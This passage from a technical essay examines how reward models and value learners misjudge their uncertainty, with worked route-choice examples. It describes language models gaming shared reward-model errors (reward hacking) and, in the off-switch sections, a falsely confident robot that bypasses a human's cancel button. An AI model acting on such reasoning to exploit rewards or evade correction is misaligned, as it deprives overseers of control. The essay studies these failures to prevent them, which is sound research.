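| Ensemble with different initial training | 90% |
| Ensemble with the same initial training | 87.3% |
| Single reward model, on average | 85.3% |

The ensembles helped, but training a language model on their scores still produced strange behaviour. In the human data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training with an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length on one task. On another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The ensemble did not prevent these changes because its members all gave such outputs high scores.

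Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. A language model in training can start producing answers for which all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### How well recent methods measure uncertainty

Newer methods reduce the computation an ensemble needs by sharing most of the network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models built on one language model with 2 billion parameters, each with only about 2,000 trainable parameters of its own. The ten models still give the same answers different scores, so a single model's score hides some uncertainty. But they all use the same representation of each answer, just as the Atari samples all used the same 65 features.

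*RewardUQ* compared two kinds of ensemble with a method that randomly switches off parts of a network to see how its answers vary, and with another that keeps a posterior over the weights in the final layer. No method was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that kept this model fixed did much better if it had already learned to predict preferences. Increasing model size brought diminishing benefits, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) similarly found that existing methods usually helped to identify reliable scores, but their performance varied between datasets.

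*RewardUQ* also found that predicted preferences were fairly well calibrated on a standard benchmark, with average errors below 10 percentage points. But it assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was correct and did not test what happens when a language model trains on the scores. A model can be well calibrated on familiar comparisons and still make a serious mistake, as the route learner did when it left out noise and got the sign of the driver's preference about speed wrong.

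### Noise, lack of data and structural error

That mistake differs from the two kinds of uncertainty that researchers usually distinguish. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, for which no amount of data can improve on a prediction of 50% heads. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Another survey, *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), describes reward models that measure one kind or the other. Some predict a range of scores for each answer, whose width measures ambiguity in human judgements. Others use a posterior over their weights to measure epistemic uncertainty.

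Structural error needs a separate category, even though it could be called a lack of knowledge. A posterior over the weight on speed does not measure the designer's ignorance of the fact that noise matters.

| Source of error | In the route example | Effect of more data of the same kind | What can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in judgements | The driver sometimes takes the road she likes less | None | Predicted variation in her choices |
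| Lack of data | 400 trips leave the weight on speed uncertain by about 0.11 | Shrinks | Posterior width, or disagreement between models with different samples |
| Structural error | The model leaves out noise | None | A test or comparison from outside the model |

Suppose five learners all leave out noise, and each sees a separate sample of 400 choices by the same driver. Their estimates of her weight on speed might be −1.14, −1.05, −0.99, −0.93 and −0.85, when the true weight is +1. The standard deviation of the estimates is 0.11, but each estimate is wrong by about 2. With 40,000 choices each, the standard deviation would shrink to about 0.011 and the error would remain.

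The spread of an ensemble whose members differ only in their random seeds can also fail to reflect the uncertainty that comes from limited data. If all five learners used the same 400 choices and found the best fit, they would give the same answer and the spread would be zero. Large neural networks do vary with the seed, because training can end at different solutions, but this variation need not match the uncertainty from limited data. Training each member on a different resample of the data addresses this directly, but Coste and colleagues gave every member all the data because models trained on less data performed worse.

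A more cautious way of combining the scores cannot supply the missing information. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules tested by Coste and colleagues are special cases or approximations of one formula:

cautious score = −τ × log(average of exp(−score/τ))

The result approaches the average score as τ grows and the lowest score as τ falls towards zero. If the scores follow a bell curve, the result is exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2τ.

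Suppose the five learners compare two equally noisy roads, one of which is a point faster. They put the slower road ahead by between 0.85 and 1.14. Whatever the value of τ, the cautious score for its lead is between 0.85 and 0.99, even though the driver prefers the faster road by 1. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is only as informative as the distribution of scores behind it. They also calculate that an estimate of the variance from five members has a typical error of about 71%, so with so few models it is hard to measure even the part of the uncertainty that an ensemble can capture.

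Using the whole distribution during training has the same limit. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, train a system to produce several responses and count only the best one under each reward function. If ten reward functions are equally likely and each favours a different response, the ideal system gives each of those responses a probability of 10%. This keeps the system from always giving the same response when its reward functions disagree. But the five route learners all favour the slower road, so a system trained on their scores would recommend that road every time.

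### Can measured uncertainty limit the error?

Methods that make a system cautious when its reward models disagree assume that disagreement indicates where the learned reward is wrong. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, writes this premise down:

expected size of the reward error ≤ f(σₘ, σₕ)

Here σₘ is the disagreement among the system's own estimates of future reward, σₕ is the disagreement among human judges, and f increases with both. The method gives less weight to rewards where either kind of disagreement is high. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward exploitation in simple grid worlds with simulated human judges. This result supports using the method for errors that come with disagreement, but it cannot show that other errors also come with disagreement.

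The premise is plausible when a reward model is accurate near its training data and its errors elsewhere vary from one model to another, as in the experiment by Coste and colleagues. With noisy judgements, training on the average score increased the variance within the ensemble by about 2.5 times, while penalizing variance limited the increase to about 20% and gave better results. In that experiment, disagreement was a useful warning that the language model had begun to exploit individual members' errors.

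The premise can also hold when a model omits something that affects people differently. For example, if a routing system left out back pain, drivers with and without it would give conflicting ratings, and σₕ would be high. The omission would appear as noise in the judgements, although the system would not identify the cause.

The missing-noise example is a counterexample. With enough choices, the five learners agree almost perfectly, so σₘ is close to zero. If three human judges also rate the roads from a map that doesn't show noise levels, they may agree too, and σₕ would then be close to zero. The weight on speed is still wrong by 2, so the error for a road that is one point faster and no noisier is also 2. For the inequality to hold, f must be at least 2 when there is almost no disagreement and, because f is increasing, at least 2 everywhere. The inequality would be true, but we could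 no longer use it to identify any rewards as safe to trust.

### Making the members fail differently

Designers could try to avoid shared errors by varying the models, the data or both. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that individual reward models can inherit systematic biases, and reviews ensembles that use different add-on components, training conditions or specialist sub-models. How much this variety helps depends on whether it removes the assumption that caused the error.

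Suppose four of the route learners remain as they are, with estimates of about −1, and the designer changes the fifth:

| Change to the fifth learner | Its estimated weight on speed | Spread of the five estimates | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0.11 | 2 |
| It also records noise, but sees the same kinds of roads | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1.9 |
| It leaves out noise, but sees roads where speed and noise are unrelated | +0.45 | 0.66 | 1.7 |

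Recording the noise barely helps if the fifth learner reports only its best estimate, because its data still cannot separate the effect of speed from that of noise. Its full posterior is more useful, since it assigns a probability of about 36% to the driver liking speed. Data from roads where speed and noise vary separately help more. With those data, the fifth learner disagrees with the others about whether she likes speed at all, and a system that uses the lowest score would no longer conclude that the slower road is better. But the designer has to find such roads without knowing that noise is the problem.

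There is evidence that greater variety helps in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues improved their ensembles just by varying the pretraining seed, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. The models still had the same design and drew on the same collection of text, so they are a limited test of what variety can achieve.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested a more varied group on a related problem, predicting how people in 12 countries had answered 60 survey questions. The six language models, from four families, shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Six models with unrelated errors would have shared only about 17%, because averaging six such errors leaves a sixth of the variance. The models predicted opinions rather than scoring answers, so the 58% figure may not apply to reward models. But it is evidence that models from different developers can make many of the same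 mistakes.

Disagreement among the models still helped identify invalid estimates. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as invalid if it was clearly more than 10 percentage points from the human result. Given one invalid and one valid estimate of a country's answers, the models disagreed more about the invalid one 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For estimates of the difference between two countries, the figure was 87%, partly because many of the models' shared errors were the same in every country and cancelled out. With only one model per family, the figure for these differences was 88%.

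Sending the most disputed cases to people therefore helped only modestly. Of the differences that Zerhoudi could classify, 63.7% were invalid. That share fell to 54.8% when the fifth of all comparisons with the most disagreement was removed. Zerhoudi also used human answers from seven countries to estimate the models' shared error on each question, then subtracted it from their predictions for the other five countries. The average error for those five fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, but the amount of disagreement between the models did not change.

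## Representations that leave room for values nobody modelled

Adding more models to an ensemble does not help if they all leave out the same consideration. A designer can instead change how the learner represents its uncertainty, by spreading the prior more widely, giving the data less weight, adding a hypothesis that all the others are wrong, or replacing probabilities with a set of acceptable reward functions. Each of these changes can reduce false confidence, but the system still needs a rule for how to act when it is uncertain.

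### Reading a reward function as evidence

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, a method for systems whose designers write a reward function by hand. Designers usually test a reward function, watch what the system does, and adjust the numbers until it behaves well. The finished function is therefore good evidence of what they want in the environments where they tested it, but poor evidence elsewhere.

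Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the method's central assumption. If R is the true reward function, the probability that a designer writes a particular proxy is

P(proxy | R) ∝ exp(true reward, under R, of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the test environment)

The system then uses Bayes' rule to infer a posterior over R from the proxy. This takes a lot of computation, because the system has to compare the proxy with others the designer could have written and work out how it would behave under each one.

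Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that crosses different kinds of terrain. Its designer plans for grass and dirt and tests it only on maps of those terrains, but the robot later comes across lava. A robot that took the reward function literally might drive through it. Under inverse reward design, the posterior for lava's weight is the same as the prior, because every possible weight would have produced the same behaviour on the test maps. The robot therefore remains unsure about lava and, if it plans cautiously, goes around it.

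The caution is essential. Suppose a designer tunes a routing app in a city where every road is paved, and the app later finds a farm track that scores 1 point higher than the main road on speed and quiet. The app assigns equal probability to −5, 0 and +5 as the value of driving on a track. The track's average lead is still 1, so an app that maximizes expected reward will choose it, as would an app that did not model this value at all. In the worst case the track scores 4 points lower than the main road, so a cautious app stays on the main road.

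Inverse reward design helps when the system has no evidence about a new feature's value, but only if the system can detect the feature. If the app's map didn't distinguish tracks from paved roads, its posterior would include no separate weight for tracks, and so no uncertainty about their value.

### When two sources of evidence disagree

A designer may also have two sources of evidence that point to different values. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said it only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. Bayes' rule would multiply the likelihoods from the two sources. If each source confidently rules out what the other supports, the product is tiny for every reward function, and normalising it gives a meaningless posterior.

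Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead propose a broader distribution and list four properties it should have. The first two concern robustness to misspecification. The distribution should include every reward function that takes each of its weights from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features. It should also include all the trade-offs that lie between the two sources.

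They illustrate the second property with an assistant that books a flight. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. The assistant can represent her values as a penalty for each dollar and each hour:

| Penalty per dollar | Penalty per hour | Source of the weights | Best flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Her statement | 9 dollars, 1 hour |
| 9 | 1 | Her past choices | 1 dollar, 9 hours |
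| 1 | 1 | One weight from each source | 2 dollars, 5 hours |
| 1 | 2 | Between the two sources | 6 dollars, 2 hours |

The first property would make the assistant consider three of these flights, and the second would add the fourth. The assistant can then ask Alice which she prefers.

The other two properties make the distribution useful for action. If both sources support the same behaviour, most of the distribution should support it too, and if they support different behaviours, each should get similar weight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the first requirement makes the method less robust, because both sources may be wrong in the same way. If Alice's statement and her past choices both leave out her fear of small planes, the distribution will too. Their method, multitask inverse reward design, searches for reward functions that fit behaviour between what the two sources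 support. In a small simulated environment, it balanced caution and usefulness well.

### Giving the data less weight

Instead of widening the prior, a designer can make the learner respond less strongly to data. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0, the learner learns nothing. The learner that saw 55 trips in 100 down the back street gave "loves quiet" odds of 4^10, or about a million to one. With η = 0.1, the odds fall to 4^1, or four to one, still in favour of the same hypothesis. After a thousand trips with the same 55% share, they return to a million to one. A fixed positive η therefore only delays false certainty. With η = 0.1, the learner also needs ten times as much data to reach a given precision when the model is right.

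Tempering works best when the learner has counted the same evidence several times. For the driver who chose a road once a week, setting η to 1/5 makes each week's five trips count as one decision. The posterior's variance becomes five times larger, which exactly corrects the overcounting.

Giving the data less weight through η works much less well when the model leaves something out. The learner that ignored noise estimated the driver's weight on speed at −1, with a standard deviation of 0.11, but the true weight was +1. Setting η to 0.1 increases the standard deviation to 0.36, which still leaves the true weight more than five standard deviations from the estimate. To bring it within two, η would have to be about 0.013, so that 400 choices counted as five. The data provide no reason to choose such a low value, because the model predicts all 400 choices as well as the true description does.

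### How SafeBayes chooses η

Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with an algorithm called SafeBayes. In their experiments, it tries 25 values between 1 and 1/256. For each one, it goes through the data in order:

1. It calculates the tempered posterior from the observations so far.
2. It gives each hypothesis a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the next observation.
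3. It averages these penalties, weighting each hypothesis by its posterior probability, and adds the result to a running total.

SafeBayes then picks the η with the lowest total. It must compute a new posterior for every observation at each value of η, so 100 observations and 25 values of η require 2,500 posteriors.

The more obvious method would average the hypotheses' predictions and then calculate one penalty. Suppose a learner gives equal weight to "80% back street" and "20% back street". The averaged prediction is 50%, for a penalty of 0.69 whichever road the driver takes. Calculated separately, the two penalties are 0.22 and 1.61, for an average of 0.92. Averaging the predictions first therefore gives a lower penalty to a mixture of bad hypotheses that happens to predict well, which is what went wrong in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiment. Choosing η by ordinary Bayesian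 methods has the same flaw, and in their tests it did not reduce η nearly enough.

SafeBayes quickly selected the correct four inputs in that experiment. It needed about twice as much data to reach a given accuracy as when the model was correct, which is reasonable because half of the points carried little information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes usually did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes, but sometimes did better. Grünwald and van Ommen report that Rianne de Heide found substantial improvements on real data, including daily temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London.

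These results concern a learner that failed to find the closest hypothesis. SafeBayes protects less against becoming certain of the closest hypothesis when that hypothesis is wrong. If a driver takes the back street on 60% of trips, the average penalty is 0.78 for "loves quiet" and 1.05 for "loves speed", so SafeBayes tends to favour values of η that make the learner commit quickly to "loves quiet". If the driver uses both roads equally, both hypotheses have an average penalty of 0.92. Every posterior then scores the same on average, and SafeBayes does not systematically favour a smaller η.

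### Rival ways to choose η

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tested SafeBayes against three other ways of choosing the learning rate η. One sets η so that the data provide as much information as would be expected if the model were correct. Another matches the posterior's spread to that of a modified bootstrap, which repeatedly reweights the data. The third resamples the data many times and adjusts η until 95% of the resulting 95% intervals contain the original estimate.

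Both tests measured how often a 95% region or interval contained the true answer. In one, a linear regression model assumed constant noise, but the real noise was up to 100 times larger at one end of an input's range than at the other. In the other, a logistic regression model estimated how much a medical measurement must improve before patients feel better, but the curve it assumed had the wrong shape. The table shows the most severe version of each test.

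| Method | Linear, 100 observations | Linear, 400 observations | Logistic, 100 observations | Logistic, 400 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrate by resampling | 98% | 95% | 74% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 87% | 84% | 75% | 29% |
| Match the information gain | 80% | 81% | 73% | 23% |
| Match the bootstrap's spread | 38% | 69% | 73% | 24% |

Resampling did best in the linear test, as expected of a method designed to achieve the right coverage. (Martin is also one of its inventors.) In the logistic test, every method failed, and more data made the failure worse.

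The difference is that the closest hypothesis has the correct coefficients in the linear test but the wrong threshold in the logistic test. In the linear test, the learner therefore only has to correct the width of its posterior. In the logistic test, changing η barely moves the centre of the posterior, so with 400 observations the estimates were typically wrong by about 0.5, while the intervals extended only about 0.35 on either side.

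Wu and Martin then replaced the logistic model with a rule that scored each threshold by how often it misclassified patients. With resampling, the intervals contained the true threshold between 93% and 97% of the time, although SafeBayes still did poorly. This worked because each patient had said whether the treatment helped, so Wu and Martin could check thresholds directly against those reports. A value learner usually sees only choices and needs a behavioural model to connect them to values.

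*Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (Frazier, Kohn and colleagues, 2023) removes the need to choose η. It replaces the likelihood with a measure of how far its slope is from zero at each parameter value, relative to how much that slope varies in the data. In large samples, the resulting intervals have the correct coverage for the closest parameter value in the model, which may not be the true one.

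### A hypothesis that none of the others is right

A more direct approach is to include "none of these" among the hypotheses. Suppose the route learner gives this catch-all a prior of 1% and splits the rest equally between "loves quiet" and "loves speed". The catch-all has to predict something, so the designer lets it give each road a probability of 50%. After 55 trips in 100 down the back street, the odds of the catch-all against "loves quiet" are

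(0.01 / 0.495) × 0.5^100 / (0.8^55 × 0.2^45) ≈ 97,000

With the catch-all included, the learner is almost certain that neither of its original hypotheses is right. The catch-all takes almost no computation and does little harm when one of the original hypotheses is correct. If the driver takes the back street on 80 trips, the odds favour "loves quiet" over the catch-all by more than ten billion to one.

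The catch-all is less sensitive than a check of absolute fit. It is the most probable hypothesis only if the driver takes the back street between 37 and 63 times. At 70 trips, the odds favour "loves quiet" over the catch-all by about 11,000 to one, although the count is 2.5 standard deviations below what "loves quiet" predicts. The result also depends on what the catch-all predicts, as Gelman and Shalizi's objection to such hypotheses implied.

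A catch-all hypothesis gains no probability when the learner's model predicts choices correctly despite missing a consideration. In the noise example, the learner's estimate is wrong but predicts the driver's choices correctly, so after 400 trips the evidence favours it by about 10^19 to one over a catch-all that gives each option a 50% chance.

Even when the catch-all is the most probable hypothesis, the system can't use it to choose a road, because it has no reward function. If the designer gives every road a reward of zero under the catch-all, the catch-all doesn't change which road has the highest expected reward. In the example with 55 trips, "loves quiet" has only about one chance in 97,000 of being right, but it would still determine the recommendation. The designer must therefore add a separate rule, such as asking the driver whenever the catch-all is the most probable hypothesis.

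### Sets of reward functions without probabilities

A learner can also report every reward function that fits the behaviour reasonably well, without saying which is most likely. Researchers call this a feasible reward set. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, construct one from several imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator, the learner needs an upper limit ε on how far that person falls short of the best possible result. It keeps a reward function R only if, for every demonstrator,

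most reward possible under R − reward the demonstrator earns under R ≤ ε

This limit replaces a behavioural model, so the learner does not need information about why people fall short or how their mistakes are distributed.

The driver who took the back street on 60% of trips and the bypass on 80% had a true weight on speed of about 0.41. If the learner allows an average shortfall of 0.4 points per trip in each pair of roads, her choices between the main road and the back street are consistent with weights from 0.25 to 0.67, and those between the bypass and the country lane with weights from 0.15 to 0.54. The overlap runs from 0.25 to 0.54 and includes the true weight. The bypass is the best choice at every weight in this range, whereas the Bayesian learner that considered only 0.2 and 0.8 sent her down the lane.

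If the learner had considered only those two weights here, it would have found neither feasible. An empty set is a clear warning that some assumption is wrong, and Bayes' rule would not have given that warning. The width of the set also depends on ε, so more trips of the same kind alone do not shrink it to a point.

However, the method needs a correct limit. If the designer had set ε to 0.1 and used only the trips involving the bypass, the set would have run from 0.21 to 0.31 and excluded the true weight. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice and suggest starting with generous ones, then tightening them while monitoring performance.

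Finding a member of the set means solving a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are one reward for each action in each situation and one number per situation for the reward available from there on. Kim and colleagues' main test used a 20-by-20 grid with five actions, which gives 2,400 unknowns. The grid had 20 portals that served as shortcuts, and each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one.

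The researchers measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the learned reward function. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard maximum-entropy method, it hardly changed, going from 0.564 to 0.550. The standard method fitted the combined behaviour of demonstrators who mostly missed the shortcuts. In a second test, language models learned to use arithmetic tools from five demonstrators who each understood one tool. The learned scores ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for the standard method.

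These tests show that feasible sets can handle poor demonstrators, but not that they can handle missing values. Suppose the learner that ignores noise allows an average shortfall of 0.3. The driver's choices are then consistent with any weight on speed from about −1.1 to +0.4. This range improves on the narrow posterior around −1 because it leaves open whether she likes speed, but it still excludes the true weight of +1.

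### Imprecise probability and infra-Bayesianism

Theories of imprecise probability represent uncertainty with a set of probability distributions. In a simple version, a learner starts with several priors and updates each one by Bayes' rule. This does not help much when the hypotheses themselves are wrong. If the prior for "loves quiet" ranges from 10% to 90%, 55 trips in 100 still leave odds between 117,000 and 9.4 million to one in its favour.

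Making each hypothesis's predictions imprecise helps more. Suppose "loves quiet" predicts only that the driver takes the back street on some fixed share of trips between 50% and 95%, and "loves speed" predicts a share between 5% and 50%. If she takes the back street on 55 of 100 trips, the best-fitting shares are 55% and 50%, and the data are only 1.7 times as likely under the first as under the second, so the learner can reasonably keep both hypotheses. If she takes it on 80 trips, the ratio is more than 200 million, so the learner can still learn from clear evidence.

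Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, extends this idea to agents that act over time. It starts from the premise that the real world is too complicated for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe exactly. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a set of probability distributions. It can specify one regularity, such as "on Mondays she takes the back street", and leave everything else open. The agent judges a plan by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set.

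This approach addresses the problem of truths outside the model because the world only has to obey some regularity that the agent can express, rather than match a complete description. The agent can then aim for at least the reward that this regularity guarantees, however complicated the rest of the world is.

The answer is harder to apply to values because the theory generally takes the reward function as given and treats the world as uncertain. A designer would therefore have to express the connection between values and behaviour as a regularity. In the noise example, "she usually takes the slower road" is true only of the roads in the data, not of roads in general. A safe hypothesis would limit the claim to roads where speed and noise rise together, but the designer could write it only after realizing that noise might matter. The guarantee no longer applies if all the agent's hypotheses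 are false.

### Choosing an action from many reward functions

A learner that keeps several reward functions needs a rule for choosing between actions. Any rule will do when one action is best under every feasible weight, as the bypass was. The rule matters for the choice between the main road and the back street, because across the feasible weights from 0.25 to 0.54, the back street ranges from scoring 1 more than the main road to scoring 0.15 less.

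Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe three approaches. Some methods pick any feasible reward function and act on it. This is optimistic, since picking a weight of 0.54 would send the driver down the main road although her true weight favours the back street. Others choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss, which here is the back street (at most 0.15, compared with 1 for the main road). A third group minimizes the average loss, which also favours the back street if all feasible weights count equally.

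Averaging requires a prior, and a prior that looks neutral can favour some plans over others. Suppose a driver can take the motorway or enter the old town, where she must turn left or right. Only her final destination matters, and the system assigns each of the three destinations an equal probability of being the best. A complete plan also specifies which way she would turn in the old town, so there are four plans. The two that enter the old town each have a probability of one third, while the two that take the motorway share that destination's one third, so each has one sixth. Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform prior over rewards generally has this kind of bias. They construct priors that make every plan equally likely, and derive a formula for the average feasible reward function, so the system can plan with that function alone.

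Worst-case rules don't need a prior, but they can be hard to compute, and Lazzati and Metelli warn that they may be too conservative. The app that avoided the farm track could have this problem, because most roads have something it has never tested, such as a new surface or an unfamiliar bridge. If it treats each of these as possibly terrible, it may advise the driver not to travel.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter defended pessimism against this charge of paralysis in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their idealized agent chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward across a set of the most probable models of the world. It can also hand control to a human mentor when its own plans look worse than the mentor's. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over falls to zero. A sufficiently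 pessimistic agent is also unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before, even if its designers did not think to forbid it.

The mentor prevents paralysis, because an agent that is afraid to try a bridge can watch the mentor cross it. But the proofs assume that the agent's set of models includes a correct model of the world, so they do not cover cases where the truth lies outside that set. Like the cautious scores for ensembles, a worst-case rule protects only against the possibilities in its set. The ideal form of the agent is also too demanding to build.

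Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest a less drastic form of caution that lets a system act while it is still learning. A household robot, for example, should be able to bake a cake before it finds out how to paint the walls. Their rule penalizes any action that would make the system less able to satisfy one of the reward functions it still considers possible. The penalty applies to each action separately, so the robot can begin an ambitious plan, then stop and ask before a step it cannot undo.

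### Asking the person

Questions can resolve uncertainty that no decision rule can, if the system asks about the right things. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot whose teacher attended to some aspects of a task and neglected others. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people.

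The robot sorts the features it can measure into three groups: well demonstrated, neglected and irrelevant. It detects neglected features from statistical patterns in the demonstrations and uses a language model to identify irrelevant ones. It then builds a new prior. For features the person demonstrated well, it keeps what it learned. For neglected features, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally likely. For irrelevant features, it concentrates the prior near zero.

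Next, the robot shows the person two movements and asks which is better. It picks the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most, usually one that differs on a neglected feature. It can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on that.

In simulation, a robot arm carried either a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. Each task had four relevant features and four distracting objects, and the simulated teacher neglected one or two relevant features in ten demonstrations. The researchers measured the true reward of the movements that the robot rated highest. The new prior beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions.

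They then tested the method with 12 people, who answered ten questions in each of two coffee tasks under four conditions. The new prior and the explanations each significantly improved the reward function the robot learned (p < 0.001 for both), and using them together helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not significantly prefer having them. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others.

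The human study was an easier test than a real household would be. The researchers specified which feature the demonstrations had neglected, so the study did not test whether the robot could identify it. They also told participants the four aims of the task, so the answers measured how well people could apply those aims rather than what they themselves valued.

This method can reveal the importance of a feature that the robot measures but has misunderstood. If a route learner records noise but has seen only roads where noise rises with speed, it could ask the driver to compare two equally noisy roads, one faster than the other. Her answers would soon show that she likes speed.

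The method is not designed to reveal a consideration missing from the learner's model. Merker and colleagues assume that the robot starts with a list of candidate features, and the robot chooses questions to reduce uncertainty about their weights. If noise is not on the list, the robot cannot choose a question for what it would reveal about noise. An explanation could even hide the omission. If a driver follows an instruction to concentrate on speed, she will ignore noise when she answers, as the robot's model assumes. An open question, such as why she prefers one road or what else matters to her, could bring up noise, but the robot would then need a way to add it to the model.

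## Whether uncertainty about values keeps a system open to correction

Asking the driver a question helps only if the system accepts her answer. She may also want to stop something the system is already doing, even though the system is confident that it should continue. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. One influential argument holds that a system that is unsure what people value will be corrigible without special instructions, because it can learn something from being stopped. If so, false confidence would remove this reason to accept correction.

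### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made this argument precise. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human, where U may be negative. If it acts without consulting her, the result is U. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. It can also announce its plan and wait for her to either allow the action (U) or switch the robot off (0).

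The argument has four premises:

- The robot's aim is to do what is best for the human, even though it doesn't know exactly what that is.
- The robot thinks that U could be positive or negative.
- The human's decision depends on U. In the simplest version, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative.
- Her decision is the robot's only source of further information about U.

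If the robot waits, it therefore gets U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones:

value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

Letting the human decide is worth more to the robot than acting, which has value E[U], or switching itself off, which has value 0. The robot has a reason to leave its off switch working, because the human will press it only when the action would have harmed her.

The third premise distinguishes a human's interruption from a random power cut, such as one caused by lightning, which carries no information about U. Waiting for a random cut is never an improvement on the better of the robot's other two options. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the first premise is also demanding, since getting an AI system to aim at a human's utility is a difficult open problem.

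### How false confidence removes the incentive

People sometimes make the wrong decision. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) showed how to find the robot's best action for any belief about U and any pattern of human error. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, whatever the stakes, and the robot knows this.

Suppose also that the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If harmful cases count as zero, the average of U is about 1.40. If beneficial cases count as zero, the average loss is about 0.40. The human lets through 95% of the benefit and 5% of the harm, so

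value of waiting = 0.95 × 1.40 − 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 1.31

Acting at once is worth only 1, so the robot waits. If its standard deviation is 0.1 instead, it assigns almost no probability to harm. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, because the human's decision only blocks a good action 5% of the time. The robot therefore acts without her. With this mean and error rate, it waits only if its standard deviation is above about 0.88.

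| Robot's belief about U | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Probability that the action is harmful, if the human presses the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, give or take 2 | 1 | 1.31 | 89% |
| 1, give or take 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | Practically zero |

The last column shows how each robot would interpret being stopped. The uncertain robot would conclude that it was probably wrong, while the confident robot would conclude that the human had made a mistake. If her errors were independent, she would have to press the switch 19 times in a row before the confident robot thought the action more likely to be harmful than not, but it would have bypassed her before the first press.

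Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for bell-curve beliefs with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

advantage of waiting = σ² × (average rise in approval per unit of U) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

The first term is what the robot gains because the human's approval depends on U, and the second is what it would lose if corrections were random. In the example with a standard deviation of 2, the first term is 0.63. The human overrules the robot 33% of the time, so the second term is 0.33, and waiting beats acting by the difference, 0.31. As σ shrinks, the first term vanishes, but the second remains as long as the human sometimes errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a related model, where a robot facing a human who is not fully rational keeps its off switch only if the robot is uncertain.

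A misspecified value learner can easily end up in the second row of the table. After 400 choices, the learner that ignored noise estimated the driver's weight on speed at −1, give or take 0.11, when the true weight was +1. Suppose it controls her car and reaches a junction where one road is a point faster than the other and no noisier. It estimates that turning onto the slower road is worth 1 more than staying on the faster one, give or take 0.11. She has a cancel button that would keep the car on the faster road, but the learner calculates that waiting for her decision is worth 0.95, so it turns without waiting. The true value of the turn is −1. If the learner had waited, she would have cancelled the turn 95% of the time, and the average loss would have been 0.05.

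The learner that also recorded noise estimated her weight on speed at −0.5, give or take 1.4. This estimate also favours the slower road, but the learner assigns a value of about 0.78 to waiting and 0.5 to turning, so it would wait and let her decide.

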